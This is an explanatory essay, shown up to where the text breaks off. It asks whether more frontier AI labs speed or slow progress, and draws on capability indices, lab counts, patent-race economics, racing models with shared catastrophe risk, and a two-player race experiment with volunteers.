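# Does a Larger Number of Frontier AI Labs Make Progress Faster or Slower?

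## Which companies count as frontier labs, and what faster progress means

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains its own general-purpose AI models, at or close to the best available. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their main products are large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and other data and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Training such a model takes a great deal of computing power, a great deal of money, and researchers who know how to do it.

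More companies train advanced models in 2026 than ever before, and people disagree about how this affects the pace of progress. Some expect rivalry to make every lab hurry. Others think it divides computing power, talent and money among too many companies. Still others think the total hardly matters, because a few leading labs, most of them in or near San Francisco, set the pace. The question affects competition policy, which usually favours more rivals, and proposals to slow AI development. People can easily misunderstand each other when they argue about it, because counts of frontier labs range from two to twelve and "faster" has at least three meanings.

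### From one leader to a crowded field

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for roughly a year no other company had a better model, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. In September 2023, the first draft of Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) described a market in which one company had a clear technological lead. By November 2024, they counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4.

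The count of 16 comes from the LMSYS leaderboard, where users compare the answers of two models and the site turns their votes into chess-style ratings. By then the original GPT-4 was rated 1186 and OpenAI's newest model 1340. Under the rating formula, a model with a 154-point lead wins about 71 per cent of the time, so a lab could be one of the 16 and still be well behind. The leaders, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, were within 54 points of each other. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had taken only 17 months to reach the top three.

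Many of the later entrants are Chinese. DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). By the summer of 2026, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all had models that Epoch AI scored well above R1.

Large American technology companies that had relied on other labs' models have also begun to train their own. Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024. In the second quarter of 2026 it opened a private preview of MAI-Thinking-1, its first in-house reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). In *AI Wars Intensify via Major LLM/Agentic Releases*, Dunlap expects MAI-Thinking-1 to take business from OpenAI. Amazon released Nova Pro in December 2024, but Epoch AI scored it slightly below the original GPT-4. Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, runs on Anthropic's Claude.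 Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that everyone else trains on, released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026.

Meta has trained models since the start, but its Llama 4 disappointed in 2025. It then set up a new lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and released Muse Spark in April 2026. Mistral, in Paris, has been releasing models since 2023. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its Inkling models in July 2026. Another start-up, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), was co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Epoch AI had no score for any SSI model at the start of August 2026, but the company still employs researchers and uses chips that could have gone elsewhere.

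National tallies usually count models instead of labs. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 59 notable models from the United States for 2025, 35 from China and 8 from South Korea, using Epoch AI's data as of 22 April 2026. A separate file of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 50, 30 and 5, using data up to 12 February.

Both versions of the chapter state that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, but the updated data undercuts this claim. It was true in February, when the breakdown by type of access listed 95 models for 2025 and 98 for 2024. The April data puts the 2025 figure at 102. Small changes in these totals mean little, because Epoch AI picks notable models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation. The totals are also a poor guide to the number of labs,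 since OpenAI alone accounts for 20 of the 2025 models, Google for 14 and Alibaba for 11.

### A scale for comparing models

Counting labs near the frontier requires measuring how good their models are. A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) stops distinguishing the best models after a year or two, because they all get nearly full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by placing models and benchmarks on one common scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes a version that uses 41 benchmarks.

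The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the model should score 50 per cent. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59 and 72 per cent, respectively. ARC-AGI therefore separates these two models better, but only within a narrow range of capability. Expected scores on it rise from 20 to 80 per cent over about 13 points of capability, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

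A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known results. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale, which is arbitrary, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When it launched the index, Epoch AI found that a gain of roughly five points went with a doubling of the METR time horizon, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete.

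The index has known weaknesses. Developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more, which would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are. Scores for existing models also change as new results come in. In Epoch AI's data from around July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, just below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. By September, Claude Fable 5 was ahead, 162.5 to 161.7. Google DeepMind, whose models the index scores, funded the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some Google DeepMind researchers helped write it. Epoch AI states that the index itself is independent.

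### How many labs there are

Some regulators classify models by the size of the training run, usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". In mid-2025 Epoch AI found 33 models above that threshold. They came from twelve developers, including Saudi Aramco and Huawei, which few people would list among the leaders.

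DeepSeek is not among the twelve, and it would not have been a year later either. Epoch AI estimates that training its V4-Pro model of April 2026 took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24. V4-Pro still outscored xAI's Grok 4 from the previous summer, which by a speculative estimate used about fifty times as much compute. All of these figures are uncertain because the largest labs no longer disclose them. When Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark results, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

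More models also pass a fixed compute threshold every year as chips get cheaper and more plentiful. Epoch AI has another definition that avoids this by counting a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five by training compute when it came out. The compute needed to qualify then changes with the field, but the size of the group is more or less fixed in advance.

Judging labs by their distance from the best model seems closer to what most people mean by "frontier lab". Epoch AI found that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven points correspond to about six months of progress. The table applies this test to each lab's best score at the start of August 2026 and includes the other two tests for comparison.

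| Test | Number | Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP (mid-2025) | 12 | Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| Within 12 months of the best score | 10 | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot, OpenAI, Thinking Machines, xAI, Z.ai |
| Within 6 months | 4 | Alibaba, Anthropic, Moonshot, OpenAI |
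| Within 3 months | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Held the top score at any time since GPT-4 | 3 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |

Google's surprising absence from the six-month row shows how much the date matters. Google DeepMind had the best model in the world in November 2025. By August, its strongest scored model was from February, and the Gemini models it had released since then all belonged to the smaller, cheaper Flash line. Its open-weight Gemma 4, from April, scored far lower. The cutoffs are also imprecise, because the uncertainty on a single score is often about four points, equivalent to more than three months of progress. Labs without a score are left out, which affects ByteDance and Microsoft, whose MAI-Thinking-1 has no score.

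The record test is more stable, but a very small difference in scores can decide whether a lab passes. xAI's Grok 4 missed the top score by 0.6 points in July 2025, well inside the margin of error. A slightly different choice of benchmarks might have made xAI the fourth lab to pass.

Which count is right depends on the argument. If the claim is that rivals make a lab hurry, the relevant companies are those close enough to win its customers. If the claim is that too many labs divide the world's chips and researchers, SSI and Aramco also count, regardless of how good their models are. People who think the leaders set the pace mostly mean the three record holders. A newcomer such as Thinking Machines raises some of these counts but not others.

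### Three meanings of faster

Faster progress most directly means that the frontier, the capability of the best model available, rises more quickly. On the ECI, that would mean gaining more than 14 points a year.

People also call progress faster when labs release models more often. This cadence can change while the frontier rises at the same speed. For example, 14 points in a year can arrive as two jumps of seven or seven jumps of two. Dunlap is describing cadence when he writes that new models now arrive in weeks instead of months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also describes cadence when it reports that the top spot has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Those changes may not all be cases of one lab overtaking another. Epoch AI's September scores also contain 17 record-setting models after GPT-4, and in eight of those cases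 OpenAI was beating its own previous record.

Releasing more models doesn't necessarily advance the frontier. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. The best of them scored 161.1, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro's score in April.

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the first lab that has it to others. The natural measure is how long that takes. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These gaps are hard to interpret because they shrink both when followers speed up and when the leader slows down. If the frontier stood still for a year, most followers would catch up, and diffusion would look very fast.

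Suppose ten new labs appear that are good at copying and do no original research. Models would be released more often and existing abilities would spread faster, but the frontier might not move at all. That would still be a large change for a company choosing a cheap model or a government worried about misuse. But we could infer little from it about when the best model will reach a new level of ability, which is what most of the dispute over the number of labs is about.

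### Adding, dividing and merging

A plain count of developers gives a small start-up the same weight as Google. The effective number of developers corrects for size. It is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. If four developers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, so the effective number is about 3.3. Four equal developers would give exactly 4. If the smallest developer broke up into ten companies with one per cent each, the plain count would rise from 4 to 13, while the effective number would rise from 3.3 to 3.4.

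The effective number of labs depends on whether it is calculated from shares of models, revenue or computing power. Stanford HAI's chart of notable models for 2025 lists 20 organisations, and their shares of those models give an effective number of about ten.

Even a good count of labs doesn't show how the number changed. Suppose the four developers above count as frontier labs and have 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of computing power.

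| Change | Labs | Effective number | Total units | Largest lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3.3 | 100 | 40 |
| A new lab arrives with 25 units of its own | 5 | 4.3 | 125 | 40 |
| The largest lab splits into two equal halves | 5 | 4.5 | 100 | 30 |
| The two largest labs merge | 3 | 1.9 | 100 | 70 |

The number of labs goes from four to five whether a new lab arrives or an existing one splits, and the effective number is nearly the same in both cases. But after the arrival, the world has a quarter more computing power and the leader can train as large a model as before. After the split, total computing power is unchanged and the largest possible training run is a quarter smaller. People who argue that more labs speed up progress often have the arrival in mind, while those who reply that more labs divide the effort assume something like the split, so both can be right about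 their own case. A merger removes a rival and allows a much larger single project.

Real cases are less clear-cut. xAI comes closest to a pure arrival. Korinek and Vipra take it as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could reach the top, though new money does not by itself create new chips. Anthropic began as a split in 2021, when a group of OpenAI employees left over the company's direction, but it then raised its own money. Alphabet formed Google DeepMind by merging two of its labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. Korinek and Vipra note that the rise of language models had caught both by surprise. The combined lab ranked second by late 2024, but nobody knows how the two would have done separately.

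While the number of labs has grown since 2023, total computing power has also grown rapidly. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. A before-and-after comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of more labs from the effect of far more computing power.

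## The view that more labs speed up progress

The record since 2023 cannot settle whether rivalry speeds up progress, so people who think it does rely on economic theory, mathematical models of the race between labs, and an experiment with volunteers. Their basic argument is that delay costs a lab more when it has rivals. A lab that spends six more months on a model may lose customers, or even the whole market, to a rival that released sooner, whereas a lab with no rivals would lose only six months of extra sales.

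Some lab leaders describe this pressure. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis replied, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, read the exchange as a sign that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals do too. Their answers are weak evidence, since an executive who wants to keep going has a reason to blame the competition.

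Frazier (2026) makes a similar argument about competition policy in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, which argues that a market with few frontier labs is bound to stagnate. One example is the American telegraph. Western Union had absorbed most of its rivals, and by 1883 it charged 38 cents to send ten words, while twenty words cost 25 cents in England. But these figures measure prices rather than the speed of invention, and the English service was itself a state monopoly, run by the Post Office since 1870. Frazier's other example is the American car industry under Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, whose models came to look alike. This example is more relevant, but Frazier does not measure how fast cars would have improved with more makers.

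### Patent races and monopolies

Economists have modelled research races since the late 1970s. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, several firms compete for one invention, and the first to make it takes the whole prize. Each firm pays for its research at the start, which gives it a constant chance of success each month. If each of n firms has a monthly chance h, the average wait for the first success is about 1/(nh) months. With a 5 per cent monthly chance per firm, the average wait is about 20 months for one firm and about 5 months for four.

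A firm also expects to win less often as rivals join, so in Loury's model it invests less. Suppose the four firms cut back until each has a monthly chance of 3 per cent. The average wait rises to about 8 months, still far below 20 months. Loury showed that, under fairly general conditions, adding firms makes the invention come sooner despite the cutback.

In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption by having firms pay for research month by month and stop once somebody wins. More rivals make the race likely to end sooner, so each firm expects to pay for less time and spends more per month. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz also published a model that year linking the structure of an industry to the speed of its research. Frontier labs commit to data centres well in advance, but they also pay salaries and electricity bills every month, like the firms in Lee and Wilde's model.

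In these models, extra labs speed up progress by making more attempts at the same breakthrough, and sometimes by leading every lab to try harder. The extra attempts help less if all the labs follow the same ideas, because the labs then tend to succeed or fail together.

Kenneth Arrow made a different case against monopoly in 1962. Suppose a lab without rivals earns $10 billion a year from its current model, and a better one would earn $14 billion. The better model is worth only $4 billion a year to that lab, because it replaces a product that already sells. A newcomer has nothing to replace and could gain up to the full $14 billion. The monopolist no longer has this reason to hold back if it expects another company to launch the better model anyway, since it would then lose the $10 billion whatever it did. OpenAI was close to being a lab without rivals for about a year after GPT-4, but one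 company over one year is too little evidence to test the theory.

In a 2005 paper, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors found that innovation among listed British companies from 1973 to 1994 rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an upside-down U on a graph. They measured competition by profit margins and innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They argue that closely matched companies innovate to get ahead of each other, while a company far behind sees little profit in catching up when competition is fierce.

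The British peak is a level of profit margins, so we cannot use it to work out how many AI labs would be too many. The explanation for the peak may still apply to AI labs. If Aghion and his colleagues are right, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were nearly level in August 2026, push each other hard, and a new lab that joins ten months behind the leader may add little pressure.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, argue that competition gives AI companies a stronger incentive to develop faster if arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledge that it may not, because a company that arrives later can use the leader's research and knows more about what customers want. They add that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it gets. Choi, Jeon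 and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that rivalry can either speed up or delay deployment. A first-mover advantage makes firms deploy AI too early, but firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

### Gan's model of the race

Classic models of patent races include a prize but no danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, and calculates how hard a given number of labs would then race. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when an AI model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field.

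Each lab develops its own models on its own computing power, which doubles every six months. It uses 5 per cent of that power for safety research, chooses how much to use for making models more capable (its research share), and uses the rest to serve customers. A higher research share shortens the takeoff period, but with diminishing returns. At a given level of capability, a lab must quadruple its computing power for research in order to double its pace.

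Speed is dangerous because safety research takes time. In the model, a year of safety research removes 64 per cent of the danger at every later stage. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of this rate over the whole period. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a probability of 75 per cent. The model assumes that a catastrophe at any one lab ruins every lab.

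A lab that takes T months to reach the end of the period chooses its research share to maximise

chance that no catastrophe occurs × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

Here p is the lab's probability of winning the commercial prize, and it depends only on head starts. Three labs that arrive together each have a one in three chance, while a lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together has a 55 per cent chance. The table explains the other symbols.

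| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three labs |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Discount rate: how much value a lab loses by waiting one month | 0.25% a month |
| Π | The commercial prize, which one lab wins | 3B |
| B | What a lab is worth without the prize | B |
| π | The prize as a share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |
| κ | How much a head start counts: each month multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ | 0.075 |
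| V | The "value of a month": how much cumulative hazard falls if every lab takes a month longer | 8.3% at a 50% research share |

If one of three equal labs could arrive a month earlier than the others, its chance of winning would rise from 33.3 to about 35 per cent. Before the change, it could expect to own B plus a third of the 3B prize, or 2B. The extra 1.7 percentage points of chance at winning 3B add about 2.5 per cent to that. Getting everything a month sooner is worth another 0.25 per cent, so the total gain is 2.75 per cent.

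Against this, the lab sets the extra danger. If all three labs arrived a month sooner, cumulative hazard would rise by V. One lab accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so its own hurry adds V/3. It will accept a month's delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 per cent, which means that V must be at least 8.25 per cent. The general condition for any number of labs is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. In the standard calibration, V rises with the research share, so labs keep adding research until V reaches the hurdle. A single rule for all the labs would set a much lower hurdle of r alone, or 0.25 per cent a month. When every lab speeds up, no lab improves its chance of winning the prize, and the industry bears all of the added risk.

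The labs therefore race because each bears only part of the risk it adds, and because a head start improves its chance of the prize at its rivals' expense. Gan removes these two forces one at a time. If arriving first did not improve a lab's chance of the prize, three labs would put 0.33 per cent of their computing power into research and take 55 months. If each lab counted all the hazard its own research adds but still competed for the prize, it would put in 3.1 per cent, which by Gan's formula means about 37 months. With both forces present, the labs put in 50 per cent and take 18 months. The combined effect is much larger because the forces multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its odds.

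### Results for two to five labs

More labs raise the hurdle in both ways. Each lab considers a smaller fraction of the danger, and it has more rivals whose share of the prize it can take. Every new lab also adds its own B, so the prize's share of the total stakes, π, falls, but (N − 1)π still rises from 0.6 with two labs to 1.0 with three and 1.3 with four.

| Labs | Racing hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
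|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

A third lab shortens the takeoff period by almost ten months and a fourth by another three and a half. A fifth makes no difference because four labs already use all the computing power not spent on safety research, leaving none for customers. The model allows this because Gan does not count customer revenue during the takeoff period. A real lab that stopped serving customers would lose that revenue, so the 95 per cent figure is better read as the fastest possible case than as a forecast.

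The numbers describe a scenario, and Gan did not estimate them from data on real labs. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that labs racing at full speed put half their computing power into research, and set κ at the value that makes three labs choose exactly that. This makes the row for three labs an assumption, so only the other rows are results.

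These results depend heavily on κ, which sets how much a head start counts and which nobody has measured. If a head start counted for half as much, three labs would put only 8 per cent into research and take 29.4 months, slightly longer than the two labs in the table. If it counted for twice as much, three labs would go as fast as four do. So how strongly the market rewards arriving first could matter as much as whether there are two, three or four labs. If all labs published every finding at once, nobody could get ahead and this reason to hurry would disappear.

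Gan's model also assumes that each added lab brings its own computing power and that the existing labs keep all of theirs. Its result therefore doesn't apply when a large lab splits in two or a newcomer outbids the others for scarce chips. On the other hand, the model leaves out the benefit of extra attempts, which favours a larger field in Loury's model. Every lab in Gan's model knows in advance when it will finish, and equal labs all finish on the same date, so a fourth lab speeds up progress only by making the other three work harder.

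The assumption about hazard is more troubling. In Gan's main version, total hazard at a given research share is the same for any number of labs. When a fourth lab arrives, the danger from each of the original three therefore drops by a quarter, even though their models haven't changed. More labs race harder partly because each has less danger of its own to worry about.

Gan also tries a version in which each lab keeps the hazard it had when there were three, so a new lab adds to the total danger without making anyone else's research safer. In this version, the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest peaks at three labs. Gan's formula gives 6.8 per cent a month for two labs, 7.5 for three, 7.2 for four and 6.8 for five. With more than three labs, each one's expected share of the prize becomes too small relative to the B that it keeps anyway. The rest of the hurdle stays at 0.75 per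 cent, so five labs would race no harder than two. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in Gan's calculations up to five, because there are more sources of danger. But this version doesn't support the argument that a fifth or tenth lab makes the others hurry.

### How much labs fear a catastrophe

In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is a lab's only reason to slow down. If that risk is small, labs need little competition to move quickly. Gan finds that once the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, impatience and shared risk are enough to push three labs past a 50 per cent research share, even if a head start does not improve their chance of winning the prize. By the same arithmetic, at about 4 per cent even a lab with no rivals would put half its computing power into research. More labs could then save at most 3.4 months, the difference between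 18.0 and 14.6 months. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10 per cent, though the surveys do not ask about a takeoff at full speed.

The risk level also matters because economists disagree about how strongly danger restrains a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025) models catastrophe as a loss that every player suffers alike. The loss appears on both sides when a player compares deploying now with waiting, so it cancels out, and danger does not restrain the race at all. In Gan's model, labs do respond to danger, but each one counts only its own share of it.

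Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find a stronger effect. They model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is high, they can hold each other back, and racing at full speed is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, the same two firms could race or go slowly depending on what each expects of the other, so the number of labs does not determine the speed.

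Their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, compares two firms with a monopolist more directly. Both firms advance at the same fixed pace, and each decides when to stop for good. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, the two together take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. They also find an upper limit on how far the two will take it, which rises as profits depend more on being ahead. In one example, the firms compete for shares of a growing market, and danger grows with capability. If being ahead doesn't affect market share, the limit is the point where a monopolist would stop, after about 1.0 unit of time. With a moderate reward for being ahead, their formulas imply that a monopolist would stop at about 1.9 and that the limit for two rivals is about 3.5.

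The pace of development is fixed in this model, so rivalry raises the frontier only by keeping firms going after a monopolist would have stopped. Rivalry may therefore determine whether AI ever reaches a dangerous level, but it would not affect how much better the best model is next year unless the monopolist would have stopped before then.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Gan's results would be less useful if rivalry sped up progress only when new labs brought new resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study the harder case, in which more firms share a fixed pool of resources. The firms compete to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first,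 and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases total speed. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where they work, explains that each firm moves a larger share of its resources from safety to speed as more rivals enter. To use invented numbers, a single firm with 100 units might spend 40 on speed and 60 on safety. If four firms with 25 units each spent 70 per cent on speed, the industry's total spending on speed would rise by three-quarters, to 70 units, without any new chips.

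With enough firms in the market, they can end up racing for AGI even though they expect it to harm them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues calculate a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm. The firms still race, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them even if they dropped out. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

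This is the best theoretical reply to the claim that a crowded field must be slower. One weakness is that total effort may rise while progress at the frontier slows, if the best models come from very large projects, as the opposite view holds. In the invented example, the four firms together put more into speed, but the largest single effort falls from 40 units to 17.5.

The reply also depends on labs having a large safety budget that they can move to speed. Gan assumes that labs use only 5 per cent of their computing power for safety research. If three labs in that model moved all of it into capability research, the share used for capability research would rise from 50 to 55 per cent, and the 18 months would shrink by only about half a month. Cutting safety work might save more time than this, because safety can also slow a lab in other ways, for example when a long round of testing delays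 a release. But a lab that already devotes almost everything to speed has little left to move. In Gan's model, the extra computing power for research comes instead from the share that serves customers, which starts at 45 per cent when three labs race.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts faster development when more firms split a fixed pool of resources, and they find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. A newcomer that brings its own chips without taking any from the others should also speed up development, as Gan finds.

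### An experiment with two-player races

These models assume that companies calculate their best response to each other. Earlier contest experiments found that people often take more risks when doing so improves their relative position, or when the winner takes most of the reward. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for the same behaviour in a race with many rounds. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, from 172 pairs.

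Each player ran an imaginary company against one opponent. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Each unsafe choice also earned 1.4 units more than a safe one, whatever the opponent did. But it raised the player's risk of a setback, which wiped out the race earnings of anyone who won or tied. A player who always chose unsafe development faced a setback risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

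The experiment did not confirm the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players with a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those with 60 per cent, and a separate test of risk appetite did not predict players' choices. But players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe development more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

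Fernández Domingos and Han then explored the data for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. The odds were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. A player who chose unsafe development half the time after an opponent's safe move would choose it about 65 to 70 per cent of the time after an unsafe one.

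The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is much weaker. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step of lead. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's opening move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the pattern reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

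Even the evidence that players responded to their opponents is uncertain. In the regression the researchers planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe response by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Some pairs may simply have contained two reckless players. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect.

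The experiment gives some support to the idea that people speed up when a rival does. It cannot show whether more rivals would make them go faster still, because every player had exactly one rival. Nobody played alone, so it also cannot show how often the same people would have chosen the faster option without a rival.

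## The view that more labs divide the effort and slow it

Competition can make every lab work harder, but it can also leave each one with fewer chips, researchers and customers than it would have without rivals. People who think more labs slow progress believe this loss outweighs the extra effort. They point to smaller training runs, experiments that several labs repeat in secret, teams that break up when rivals hire their members, and profits too low to attract large investments.

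### Smaller runs and repeated experiments

The largest possible training run depends on how much computing power a single lab controls. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that if the US government merged the country's private AI resources into one project, the merger alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

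That gain comes only once, because after the merger the largest run could again grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Berg and Ho also warn that a big jump in scale takes time, because labs first need smaller runs to find out what goes wrong. They suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected and needed much more human effort.

Splitting the effort may slow progress most when it leaves labs too small to train a frontier model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle powers pool their data, research and pre-training (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) to reach the frontier. But it also recommends that they concentrate on approaches that don't require matching the leaders' scale.

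Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that most of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Many experiments show only that an idea doesn't work, and if three labs try the same bad idea in secret, each uses computing power to learn the same thing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. A factory owner who doubles every input can make at least twice as many goods, but a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing.

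*AgentRxiv* (2025) measured something similar with AI agents in place of human researchers. Three automated labs worked in parallel and could read each other's finished papers. They reached higher accuracy sooner than a single automated lab, but cost $280 in total instead of $92. Each of the three wrote 40 papers, as the single lab had, so the cost per paper hardly changed. Some of the extra papers covered similar ground because no lab could see the others' unfinished experiments. Companies that keep their methods secret probably duplicate more work than these labs did.

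### An illustration with a fixed stock of chips

A simple example shows how much extra effort competition would have to produce to make up for the division. Suppose the world has a fixed stock of computing power (whether it does is a separate question) and N labs split it equally. A fraction s of each lab's findings reaches every other lab. If the labs together do as much research as one lab would have done with the whole stock, each does 1/N of it and receives s/N from each of its N − 1 rivals. Compared with the single lab, its effective research is

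(1 + s(N − 1)) / N

To break even, competition must multiply the share of computing power that labs use for research by

N / (1 + s(N − 1))

With three labs, the research share must triple if no findings leak, or rise by 50% if half of them do.

Dividing the effort reduces each lab's pace by less than it reduces its research. In Gan's model, quadrupling a lab's computing power for research only doubles its pace, so pace varies with the square root of effective research. Three labs that share nothing each have a third of the single lab's research and move at 58 per cent of its speed. The table shows how long labs would need to match the single lab's progress over 12 months if they didn't raise their research share.

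| Labs | Break-even rise in research share, no leaks | Months needed, no leaks | Break-even rise, half of findings leak | Months needed, half leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 12.0 | none | 12.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 times | 17.0 | 1.3 times | 13.9 |
| 3 | 3.0 times | 20.8 | 1.5 times | 14.7 |
| 5 | 5.0 times | 26.8 | 1.7 times | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 times | 37.9 | 1.8 times | 16.2 |

When half of all findings leak, going from one lab to three delays progress by 2.7 months, and going from three to ten adds only another 1.5. The research share never has to rise by more than a factor of 1/s, where s is the fraction of findings that leak. That limit is two in this case, and there is no limit if nothing leaks.

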